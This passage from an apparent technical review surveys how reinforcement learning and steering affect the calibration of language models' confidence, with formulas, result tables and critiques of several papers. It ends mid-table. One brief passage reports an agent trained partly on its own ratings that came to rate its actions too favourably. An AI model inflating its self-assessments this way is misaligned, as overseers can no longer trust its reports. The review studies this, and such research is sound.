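Ma and colleagues give a formal argument that a correctness reward leads to overconfidence. Take a single training question, and let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model writes the complete response $y$. If $Y^+$ is the set of responses that end in the right answer, the expected reward is

$$J = \sum_{y \in Y^+} \pi(y)$$

The expected reward is a linear function of the response probabilities, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Under these constraints, a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner of the allowed region, where one response has probability 1. A model that always writes the same correct response therefore earns the highest possible reward.

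Ma and colleagues state this as a result about every optimal model, but their detailed proof supports a weaker claim. Any distribution over correct responses gives $J = 1$, so a model that splits its probability equally between two correct solutions does as well as one that puts it all on a single solution. The reward therefore allows collapse without requiring it, but nothing in the reward preserves variety, as an entropy term (a bonus for spreading probability) would. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) also notes that training for average reward can, in practice, leave most of the probability on a single output.

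Even complete collapse doesn't harm calibration on the training question, because the model is 100% confident and always right. A model can only be overconfident if it gets some answers wrong, so the argument has to extend to new questions. Ma and colleagues reason that a model's output scores change continuously with its input, so a question close to a training question will also get a response with probability near 1. But the right answer can change abruptly, as it does when someone alters one number in a maths problem. This is plausible, but they don't prove it. They don't show how far the near-certainty extends, or that the model stays as certain when questions get harder or less familiar.

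Rewarding only right answers can cause miscalibration more directly, as in the previous section's example of questions that a model cannot tell apart. The model that earns the most reward always answers A, so it is fully confident but only 60% accurate, even on the training questions. The collapse proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the model can learn a separate distribution for each question.

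### When sharpening becomes collapse

Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* how a model can lose correct solutions even though the reward treats them all alike. They call sharpening moderate if no correct solution loses probability, and over-sharpening if any does.

In GRPO, each response's *advantage* $A$ is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With unlimited samples and a penalty $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, the best model gives each response $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)e^{A/\beta}$, the exponential form from the previous section. All correct responses have the same advantage, so their probabilities grow by the same factor and over-sharpening cannot happen.

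Real training uses small groups, often of eight attempts. Each group pulls the model toward

$$\hat\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{N_y A_y}{\beta G}\right)$$

where $N_y$ is the number of times $y$ appears among the $G$ attempts, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a solution doesn't appear in the group, its exponential factor is 1 and its new probability is $\pi_0(y)/Z$. When $Z$ is above 1, every absent solution loses probability, including the correct ones. Fan and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the least likely correct solution in the group is still more likely than the most likely wrong one, which is typical of problems that the model already solves well.

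Suppose a model uses one correct method 50% of the time and another 10% of the time, and makes the same mistake in the other 40%. The second method will be missing from 43% of groups of eight. If a group contains five uses of the first method and three mistakes, then with $\beta = 1$ the formula gives 70% to the first method, 21% to the mistake and 8.6% to the second method. The second method is correct, but its share has fallen from 10%, so it is less likely to appear in the next group.

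A loss on one question can spread to others because the model uses the same parameters for every question. Fan and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny classifier that had four labels: Cat, Dog, Persian and Siamese. They trained it only on Persian cats and rewarded both "Cat" and "Persian". The classifier always ended up with its probability on one of these two labels, and which one depended on chance in the early samples. Larger groups delayed this collapse but did not prevent it. The classifier also got worse at labelling Siamese cats, and declined faster when the two breeds' inputs were more alike.

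If the classifier comes to favor "Persian", it will presumably be confident and wrong about Siamese cats, which would show on a small scale the step missing from the collapse proof. But Fan and colleagues did not measure calibration, and a large language model has far more capacity to treat related questions differently. Over-sharpening also doesn't always affect confidence in the answer. If two methods lead to the same final answer, losing one of them doesn't change how often samples agree.

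Over-sharpening seems to do modest harm in real models. To counter it, Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths with extra weight on correct answers to hard problems. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 64.2% to 65.6%, and the share of problems with at least one right answer in eight attempts from 71.3% to 73.8%.

### A fault in one algorithm

Dividing by the standard deviation slowed the collapse in the cat experiment, but with another kind of reward it causes overconfidence. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) trained models to predict the probability of chance events, rewarding them with the logarithm of the probability they gave the actual outcome. This reward should produce calibrated probabilities, and it did with two other RL algorithms, but GRPO, which includes the division, pushed predictions toward 0 and 1. When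 Qwen3-4B predicted the results of gene-editing experiments, its ECE was 0.29 after standard GRPO, but 0.04 or less after GRPO without the division or after either of the other algorithms. Its AUROC was also slightly lower with the division (0.69 against 0.72).

For example, suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model's group contains predictions of 70%, 80% and 90%. The standard deviation of the three rewards is 0.10 if the event happens and 0.45 if it doesn't. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation therefore shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than four times as much as the gain from it. The average advantage is then 0.70 for the 90% prediction and only 0.08 for the correct prediction of 80%. Without the division, the correct prediction has the highest average advantage.

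*AlphaBet* (2026), which describes a system for forecasting events, shows that the division can also flatten a forecast or shift it between outcomes, depending on the spread of the rewards. A 1-or-0 reward on problems with fixed answers does not create this particular imbalance, because each problem has only one possible outcome. But most experiments on correctness-reward RL use GRPO or a variant of it, so some of their results may reflect the algorithm and not the reward.

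### Confidence rises, but accuracy often rises faster

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on maths problems, with its long-reasoning mode switched off and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Its mean token-probability confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Because better accuracy can lower ECE while a model becomes more overconfident, they also report *positive calibration error* (PCE), which counts only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy. These are the averages over five maths benchmarks:

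| Signal | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Before RL | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probability | After RL | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | Before RL | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence | After RL | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues emphasise that PCE for token probability rose from 0.312 to 0.362. But ECE fell on the same benchmarks, and so did PCE for stated confidence. Both signals became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and stated confidence ended up close to chance.

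The sizes of these changes are uncertain because the reported figures conflict. By the paper's formula, PCE adds up some of the terms that make up ECE, so it should never be larger, yet after training PCE is 0.362 and ECE is 0.248. ECE also cannot be smaller than the gap between mean confidence (98%) and accuracy (60.4%), which is about 0.38. The mean-confidence figures therefore probably come from different responses or a different calculation.

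RL on programming problems gave better results. The AUROC of token probability rose on all three benchmarks, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788, and ECE fell on two. The effect on discrimination therefore depended on the subject, even within one study of one model.

Damani and colleagues tested what happens when the questions differ from those in training. They started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and trained one model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, and another on maths. In two thirds of the HotpotQA examples they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had to guess, and a lucky guess earned the full reward. The table shows stated confidence before and after RL:

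| Training | Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Maths | Three maths sets | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
| Maths | Five other sets | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |

RL lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar questions and raised it on unfamiliar ones. For the HotpotQA model, adding accuracy and ECE gives an average stated confidence of about 93% before training and 100% after, on both kinds of question. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 23 points, which more than offset the rise of about seven points in confidence. On the unfamiliar questions, accuracy barely changed, so the extra confidence added to the calibration error.

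The model's confidence ratings were already poor before RL made them worse. Their AUROC was 0.54, only slightly better than chance, and they averaged 93% on questions that the model mostly got wrong. The training prompts never asked for a confidence rating, so the drift to 100% was a side effect of learning to answer.

The model's responses still contained evidence of which answers were wrong. Damani and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to read a question and the first model's response and judge whether the answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.66 on HotpotQA and 0.78 on maths, compared with 0.50 and 0.47 for the first model's own ratings. On unfamiliar questions, the classifier's AUROC was only 0.58 and 0.55. This approach also requires a second large model and marked answers to train it on.

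### Supervised fine-tuning against RL

If the reward is to blame, training on the same questions without a reward should do better. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared SFT with GRPO on three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and judgements of whether a prompt was safe. They used 500 training examples for each task and measured confidence by the probability of the token that gives the decision. On CommonsenseQA, the results were:

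| Model | Accuracy: start / SFT / RL | ECE: start / SFT / RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.5% / 68.6% / 73.7% | 0.299 / 0.074 / 0.244 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.0% / 79.1% / 81.8% | 0.210 / 0.088 / 0.170 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% / 81.3% / 83.8% | 0.168 / 0.060 / 0.148 |

SFT had a lower ECE than RL in all 12 comparisons across four test sets, two of which differed from the training data. RL had the higher accuracy in 11 of the comparisons. RL also had a lower ECE than the starting model every time, but confidence stayed between 97% and 99% on CommonsenseQA, so the improvement came from higher accuracy. In this experiment, the starting model was already overconfident, and RL did not correct this.

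Yaldiz and colleagues then looked for the reason. They drew 64 responses to each question from the starting models and found that the decision token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of them. They also replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to a different decision. The model switched to the new decision in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability near 1. The decision token therefore does little more than repeat the conclusion of the reasoning.

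They conclude that RL cannot fix calibration because it has no well-calibrated responses to reinforce. The samples do lack such responses, but a 1-or-0 reward would not favour them even if they existed, because a wrong decision scores 0 whether the model gives it a probability of 60% or 99%. The lack of well-calibrated responses matters more when the reward depends on confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that, in that kind of training, models whose stated confidence starts in a narrow range explore too few alternatives.

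The comparison is not a clean one, because the SFT models learned to give the decision token immediately, while the RL models reasoned first. Since reasoning pushes the decision token's probability to nearly 1, much of SFT's advantage may come from answering directly. SFT can also do harm. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracks 12 confidence measures through SFT on six models and three datasets. The measures' ability to rank answers sometimes fell by as much as 0.29 from one pass through the training data to the next, on a scale where a random order scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

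### Reasoning at length can improve stated confidence

Some models that reason at length before they answer are better at stating their confidence, even though RL that rewards only right answers is a common way to make such models. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with their ordinary counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models did better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. That count may be slightly off, because the printed results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error. On trivia questions, GLM-Z1 was about as accurate as the ordinary GLM-4 (82% against 81%), but its ECE was 0.029 against 0.084 and its AUROC was 0.78 against 0.68.

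Yoon and colleagues attribute the better calibration to the style of reasoning, in which the model tries alternatives and rechecks its work. Calibration improved as the reasoning went on and dropped when they removed this behavior from the reasoning. Ordinary models also improved when examples in the prompt led them to reason the same way. The study doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because the paired models also differ in other parts of their training. One of the six reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen, learned to reason by imitating another model's solutions.

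The contrast with Damani and colleagues' results is smaller than it looks. Their HotpotQA model averaged only 92 tokens per response and did not reason about its confidence. When they prompted it to do so, its ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 elsewhere, but most of the overconfidence remained. RL may indirectly make a model's stated confidence more accurate if it leads the model to check its work, but not if it teaches the model to answer quickly.

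### Before, during and after the reasoning

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, ran a better-controlled comparison, training three variants of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of maths problems. The SFT variant learned to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions, including the reasoning. The RL variant used GRPO with a 1-or-0 reward. The third used *on-policy distillation*, in which the model writes its own attempts and the stronger model supplies target probabilities for each token.

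Their confidence score at each token is

$$c = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v \in V_k} \log p(v)$$

where $V_k$ contains the $k = 20$ most likely next tokens. The score is high when one token takes nearly all the probability, because the other 19 then have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. It is not itself a probability, so it can rank problems or solutions but has no ECE.

They first used the score at the very start of the response to predict whether the model would solve the problem, meaning that the most common of its many answers would be right. Later they scored finished solutions by their average confidence. For each problem they took 256 solutions and compared a vote among all of them with a vote among the most confident tenth. These are averages over four maths benchmarks:

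| Variant | AUROC before reasoning | Vote among all | Vote among top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RL | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the RL model's confidence was misleading, since it tended to be higher on the problems that the model went on to fail. It still carried information, because reversing the ranking would change the AUROC from 0.32 to 0.68, the best of the four. The signal may be weak at this point partly because the model has not yet worked anything out. In the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, base models' sample agreement is calibrated only when they can predict, before they start writing, how likely they are to reach each answer. An inability to predict this would explain an uninformative score but not a reversed one. The first token of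 a maths solution is often part of a stock opening, so the reversal may have more to do with phrasing than with the model's assessment of the problem, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

The RL model's correct and incorrect attempts had almost the same confidence at first, but the correct ones had clearly higher confidence once the model had settled on an approach. The SFT model had a steadier gap throughout, which made its confidence the most useful for abandoning bad attempts early. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, stopping the least confident attempts until only 30% of the tokens remained raised the SFT model's accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9%. The RL model did best when half the tokens remained, rising from 21.6% to 25.1%, and its accuracy fell with heavier cuts. With on-policy distillation, the gap reversed late in the reasoning, when wrong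 attempts had higher confidence than correct ones.

Once the solutions were complete, the RL model's confidence was the most useful of the four. Voting among only the most confident tenth of its solutions added 5.4 points to its score, while the same filter lowered the SFT and distilled models' scores by about five points each. Calculating confidence from only the last 40% of each solution, and voting among the most confident twentieth, raised the RL model's score to 63.5%. Much of the gain came from the two AIME sets, which have 30 problems each, but the filter also raised accuracy from 83.2% to 86.7% on MATH500, which has 500. The collapse proof assumes there are no entropy or distance penalties, but this RL run included small ones, which may have preserved some of the variation in confidence.

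The improvement is compatible with the fall in AUROC that Ma and colleagues measured on maths. Their AUROC pools answers to different problems, so it partly reflects whether the model is less confident on harder problems. The vote compares solutions to the same problem. RL could make a model's confidence less sensitive to a problem's difficulty while making the model better at picking out the good solutions.

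The claim that RL damages calibration is therefore too broad. The strongest evidence for it comes from stated confidence, which became uninformative in Damani and colleagues' experiments and, on unfamiliar questions, less accurate. For token probabilities, whether the claim holds depends on when they are read and what they are used for. If a system used the first-token probabilities of Li and colleagues' RL model to decide which problems to send to a larger model, it would tend to send the wrong ones. But using token probabilities to choose among the same model's finished solutions would work better than counting votes alone.

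## Reinforcement learning that rewards confidence itself

Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers needs a right answer for every training problem, and for many problems one is unavailable or too expensive to write. Rewarding confidence avoids this requirement by scoring each attempt on how certain the model was. Because the training aims to raise confidence, any damage to calibration should be easiest to see with this method. Most of the experiments used maths problems and open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

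### What the model is paid for

Let $p_t$ be the model's distribution over the $V$ tokens of its vocabulary at step $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used negative entropy as the reward:

$$r = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} H(p_t)$$

It reaches its maximum, zero, when the model is certain of every token. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) proposes *self-certainty*, the average distance of each distribution from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token a probability of $1/V$:

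$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_t) = -\frac{1}{TV}\sum_t\sum_{v}\log\bigl(V\,p_t(v)\bigr)$$

Unlike negative entropy, which it resembles, self-certainty gives equal weight to every token in the vocabulary, including thousands that the model would never write. Suppose there were only four tokens, with probabilities of 49%, 49%, 1% and 1%. If the two unlikely ones fall to 0.01% each, self-certainty rises from 1.3 to 3.6, although the model is no closer to choosing between the two likely ones. Entropy falls only from 0.79 to 0.70 (in natural logarithms).

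Sequence probability rewards the probability of the whole response:

$$r = \prod_t p_t(y_t)$$

Some methods take its logarithm and divide by the length, which gives the average log-probability per token. Majority agreement ignores token probabilities and compares the final answers of several attempts:

$$r(y) = \mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{answer}(y) = \text{most common answer}\bigr]$$

This is the reward in test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on the same unmarked questions that it has to answer.

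### Gains without any answers

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained six instruction-tuned models with the entropy reward and tested them on five benchmarks. Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations. Part of the gain could come from learning to put the answer where the marking program looks for it, so they also trained models with a reward for correct formatting alone. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

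| Benchmark | Before | Format reward | Entropy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 90.6% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| AMC (school competition) | 42.3% | 45.8% | 51.8% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 11.0% | 15.6% | 27.0% |
| GPQA (PhD-level science) | 31.1% | 33.8% | 36.5% |

The entropy reward beat the format reward in 25 of the 30 combinations. Rewarding attempts at random raised this model's average over the five benchmarks from 50.2% to 52.8%, the same as the format reward. The entropy reward raised it to 57.7%, so roughly a third of its improvement required no information about confidence.

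On every benchmark except GSM8K, the models trained on the test questions, though without the answers. On GSM8K, which has separate training questions, the entropy reward beat the format reward by ten points on Mistral-7B and by a point or less on two Qwen models specialised in maths. It did slightly worse than the format reward on the other three models. The study is therefore better evidence that a model can improve on the questions it trains on than that the improvement carries over to new ones. *CoRE* (2026) reports larger gains from majority agreement, averaging 20.4 points over the untrained model across 42 pairs of models and benchmarks.

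Prabhudesai and colleagues observed that confidence and accuracy rose together during training and concluded that the model is well calibrated overall. That does not follow, because both would also rise if confidence climbed from 60% to 99% while accuracy climbed from 50% to 55%. The researchers report no ECE and acknowledge that overconfidence could make the method fail catastrophically.

### Each update multiplies the odds of the favourite answer

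He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what majority agreement does to a model's answers. As in preference training, the best possible model multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, where $\beta$ here sets the penalty for moving away from the current model. Responses with the majority answer have a reward of 1 and all others 0. If $p$ is the total probability of the majority answer, a full update changes it to

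$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not that answer is right. He and colleagues prove that repeated updates push $p$ to 1, provided that the same answer keeps winning the vote and every step makes some real progress. They sketch a similar argument for the entropy and probability rewards. Self-certainty needs a separate analysis because, as in the four-token example, it doesn't always favour the more probable response.

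On a set of questions, a calibrated model might give its top answer a probability of 40% and three other answers 20% each. With $\beta = 1$, three full updates raise the top answer's probability to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. The top answer is still right on only 40% of the questions, so the model is now overconfident by 53 percentage points. The Brier score for predicting whether the top answer is right worsens from 0.24 to 0.52.

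Accuracy improves at the same time. Before training, a single sampled answer was right 28% of the time, because the model often gave one of the rivals (0.4 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 × 0.2). After three updates it is right 39% of the time. The limit is 40%, the accuracy of a majority vote before training. In this example the training teaches the model nothing about the questions. It makes a single answer nearly as accurate as a majority vote, but it removes the disagreement between samples that showed how doubtful the vote was. A developer who tracks only accuracy will see the 11-point gain and miss this loss.

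Each step of real training makes only part of the full update. If every step covered a tenth of the distance, the favourite would need about 40 steps to reach 93%. In the theorem, the penalty is also measured from the current model, which changes at each step. A penalty always measured from the original model would stop the process at the first full update, at 64% in this example, but only if $\beta$ were large. Prabhudesai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, which would restrain the process very little.

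He and colleagues checked the prediction by training on four maths problems one at a time, with 1,024 attempts per step. On each problem, the most common answer began with between 7% and 15% of the attempts, stayed in the lead throughout, and had between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps. With the more usual eight attempts, the most common answer can change by chance. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this sampling noise, which more attempts would reduce, from cases where the majority would be wrong however many attempts one drew.

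### Accuracy rises, then falls

In longer runs, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems, using majority agreement as the reward. At first the model matched or beat the same model trained with correct answers on three competition benchmarks, but then its accuracy fell while agreement among its attempts kept rising. The same pattern occurred when the reward was self-certainty, sequence probability, token entropy or average log-probability. Tuning the sampling temperature, batch size, penalty and number of attempts changed when the decline came but rarely prevented it. The most stable combination they found lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

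The rewards failed in different ways. Training with majority agreement or self-certainty degraded gradually, without a collapse in the first pass through the data. Sequence probability led to very short responses, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Both per-token averages led to repetition. Once a phrase has occurred several times, a model predicts its next occurrence with near certainty, so repeating it improves the average. When responses become very short or repetitive in these ways, the confidence score no longer measures anything about the answer.

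Rewarding self-certainty can also reduce accuracy, although it once seemed to be an exception. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* reports that accuracy stayed near its peak with a self-certainty reward but declined steadily with an entropy reward. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used self-certainty to train three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and all three improved at first and then declined. On Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty kept increasing while accuracy on held-out maths problems fell to zero.

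Their own method compares attempts at several levels, from the most to the least certain tokens, and rewards an attempt only if it wins most of the comparisons. By the end of this training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on 12 benchmarks had risen from 24.0% to 39.2%. Training on plain self-certainty reached 34.5% at its best checkpoint (a saved version of the model), and RL with correct answers reached 36.1%. Choosing the best checkpoint requires problems with known answers, so developers may still need some answers to decide when to stop, even if the training itself uses none.

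The sharpening theorem alone does not explain why accuracy falls. If each question's majority answer stayed the same, accuracy would settle at that of the original majority vote, which is normally higher than the model's starting accuracy. The majority answers must therefore change during training. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The share of questions with a correct majority answer declined steadily before accuracy dropped sharply. Excluding questions with wrong majority answers kept training stable. Sharpening wrong answers on some questions seems to change the model's answers to others, until correct answers that were the most common no longer are. The reward does not prevent this, since a model that gave the same answer to every question would earn the maximum.

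According to He and colleagues, *No Free Lunch* (2025) offers another explanation, attributing the early gains to better formatting and the later decline to the loss of uncertain linking words that help a model reason. He and colleagues object that the base models in their tests had higher entropy than the fine-tuned versions but collapsed sooner. The two explanations are compatible, though only Wang and colleagues tested theirs by removing the suspected cause.

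A limited supply of correct answers can also prevent much of the damage. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which majorities were wrong and which of those would mislead the training most. They obtained the true answers for 20% of the questions, kept the majorities that looked reliable and dropped the remaining questions. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks:

| Model | Before | Majority answers | True answers for 20% | True answers for all |
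|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.9% | 23.2% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.7% | 32.0% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% | 36.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Choosing the 20% at random and using majority answers for the rest was no better on average than using majority answers for everything. Checking answers with an outside tool may also work. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and how such checks can overturn it.

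### When the model's favourite answers are right

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems, with average log-probability as the reward. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the model became surer of the answer it had started with. After this training, wrong answers would have been harder to find using the model's confidence.

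Training on one problem can nonetheless help with another. He and colleagues took six problems on which the model's most confident attempts were mostly wrong, trained the model on each alone, and then tested it on two unseen problems. Its answers to both went from wrong to right. Training on those two problems directly had also corrected its answers, so its most confident attempts at them were already mostly correct. The training seems to make a model follow its most confident attempts on other problems too, which helps wherever those attempts are good, but two favourable test problems can't show how often they are.

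He and colleagues describe the condition for success as an alignment of confidence with correctness. This differs from calibration, because the training requires the right answer to lead on each question, even if only slightly. The calibrated model in the example above favoured the wrong answer on 60 questions in 100, and sharpening made it certain of those 60 wrong answers. A badly underconfident model that slightly favoured the right answer on every question would improve greatly in both accuracy and calibration.

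Some models last much longer than others before collapsing. He et al. recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards matched those that the correct answers would have given. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models took between 14 and 195 steps to reach this point, and the models that lasted longer also gained more from RL with correct answers. In a separate comparison, Llama-3.1-8B had failed by step 40, while a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept more than 80% of its rewards accurate throughout.

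The amount of training data also affects whether the model collapses. In runs of 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems never led to collapse, and training on 512 or more always did. With 32 problems, the model moved about half as far from its starting distribution as with 512. He and colleagues suggest that it learns a few isolated answers without changing its general behaviour. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 was similarly stable and raised accuracy on those problems and on AIME 2024, so test-time training looks like a reasonable use of the method.

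"Safe" here refers to accuracy. In the most extreme run, the model trained on 32 problems selected so that nearly all the majority answers were wrong. Accuracy on other benchmarks still improved. On the 32 problems, the model's attempts increasingly agreed, and after 100 steps every majority answer was wrong. If sample agreement is read as confidence, this is close to the worst possible calibration. This matters for test-time training, where people use the model's answers to the same questions it trains on.

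### The few direct measurements of calibration

Most of these papers judge the training by accuracy, so the case for calibration damage rests largely on the theorem and on confidence rising while accuracy falls. van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, are an exception. They started ten responses to each prompt from the ten most likely first tokens and scored each response by

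$$c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(p_i^{(1)} - p_i^{(2)}\bigr)$$

where $M$ is the number of tokens in the final answer, and $p_i^{(1)}$ and $p_i^{(2)}$ are the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each position. They then treated higher-scoring responses as preferred ones, and trained on these preferences with either PPO and a reward model, or DPO:

| Model and test | Accuracy: start / PPO / DPO | ECE: start / PPO / DPO |
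|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5% / 61.1% / 59.8% | 0.251 / 0.196 / 0.309 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 97.0% / 97.0% / 97.1% | 0.161 / 0.051 / 0.188 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6% / 88.1% / 84.7% | 0.122 / 0.125 / 0.174 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.1% / 98.8% / 96.1% | 0.074 / 0.078 / 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 53.7% / 58.6% / 50.7% | 0.429 / 0.419 / 0.382 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiArith | 79.4% / 78.1% / 71.6% | 0.208 / 0.184 / 0.251 |

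PPO lowered ECE in four of the six cases, and DPO raised it in five. Van Niekerk and colleagues conclude that rewarding confidence restores calibration, which overstates how well DPO did. The two largest improvements under PPO also have simpler explanations. If Phi-2 was overconfident in every group, adding its accuracy and ECE gives its average confidence, which was about 80% before PPO and 81% after. Its accuracy rose while its confidence barely changed. Ma and colleagues warn that ECE can fall during RL for this reason. After DPO, the same sum is 91%.

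Gemma, by contrast, was underconfident on ARC Easy, a set of elementary science questions. It answered 97% of them correctly, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.03 of its ECE of 0.161. The rest must have come from underconfidence, so raising its confidence was the right correction.

This training also lacks the feedback loop in the theorem. The original model scored all the responses once, before training, so a response's reward could not rise as the model grew more confident. van Niekerk and colleagues warn that repeated rounds might produce highly confident but misguided reasoning, and that the method may reinforce errors where the model is confident but lacks the facts. They report no AUROC or Brier score, so the effect on discrimination is unknown.

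Stated confidence has been studied even less. In *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (2026), an agent (a model that carries out tasks in several steps) received rewards partly from its environment and partly from its own ratings of its actions. Without an extra reward for keeping the ratings in line with real results, up to 60% of the agent's ratings were positive. This version rated itself significantly higher than the one trained with the extra reward, and it completed fewer tasks.

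## Steering a model toward high confidence

The training methods in the previous sections usually changed accuracy and confidence together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to a change in calibration. Steering doesn't change the model's parameters, so researchers can ask the same model the same questions with and without it. The most detailed test of steering toward high confidence is the abstention study of Gemma 3 27B by Kumaran and colleagues. Two companion studies, on the same model and its successor Gemma 4 31B, deal with stated confidence.

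### How the researchers built the vector

Kumaran and colleagues turned difficult factual questions from SimpleQA into four-option multiple-choice questions, then added a fifth option for abstaining. Every question had a correct answer, but the prompt warned that some might not and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Gemma replied with a single digit, and the researchers took the probability of each digit as its confidence in that option. Its raw confidence was far too high, with an ECE of 0.39 on the four-option version. Temperature scaling, fitted on 1,000 other questions, reduced this to 0.03. The confidence figures below include this correction.

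To build the vector, they recorded Gemma's activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to give its answer. For each question they calculated the margin

$$m = \max_{i \in \{1,\dots,4\}} C_i - C_5$$

where $C_i$ is the confidence in a real option and $C_5$ the confidence in abstaining. They ranked the questions that Gemma had answered correctly by this margin, then chose 25 from the top 75 and 25 from the bottom 75, keeping the positions of the chosen answers balanced. In the high group, confidence averaged 64% for the best real option and 12% for abstaining. In the low group the averages were 29% and 27%, so Gemma had come close to abstaining. As usual, the vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations, and low-confidence steering subtracts it.

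Using only correct answers to build the vector keeps it from encoding a difference between right and wrong answers. Nothing in its construction would therefore make it raise Gemma's confidence more on the questions that Gemma can get right.

The researchers scaled the vector to 3% of the size of the activations, multiplied it by a strength of 0.5 to 2, and added it at one layer at a time. They tested the vector on 500 questions they had not used to build it. The effect peaked at layer 31 of 62, and the results below are averages over layers 30 to 40.

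### More right answers and more wrong ones

Gemma abstained on 66.5% of the questions under the strongest low-confidence steering and on 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence steering. Coverage therefore rose from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy on the answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. The modest fall in accuracy hides a large rise in the number of errors, which is easier to see in counts per 100 questions:

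| Steering | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
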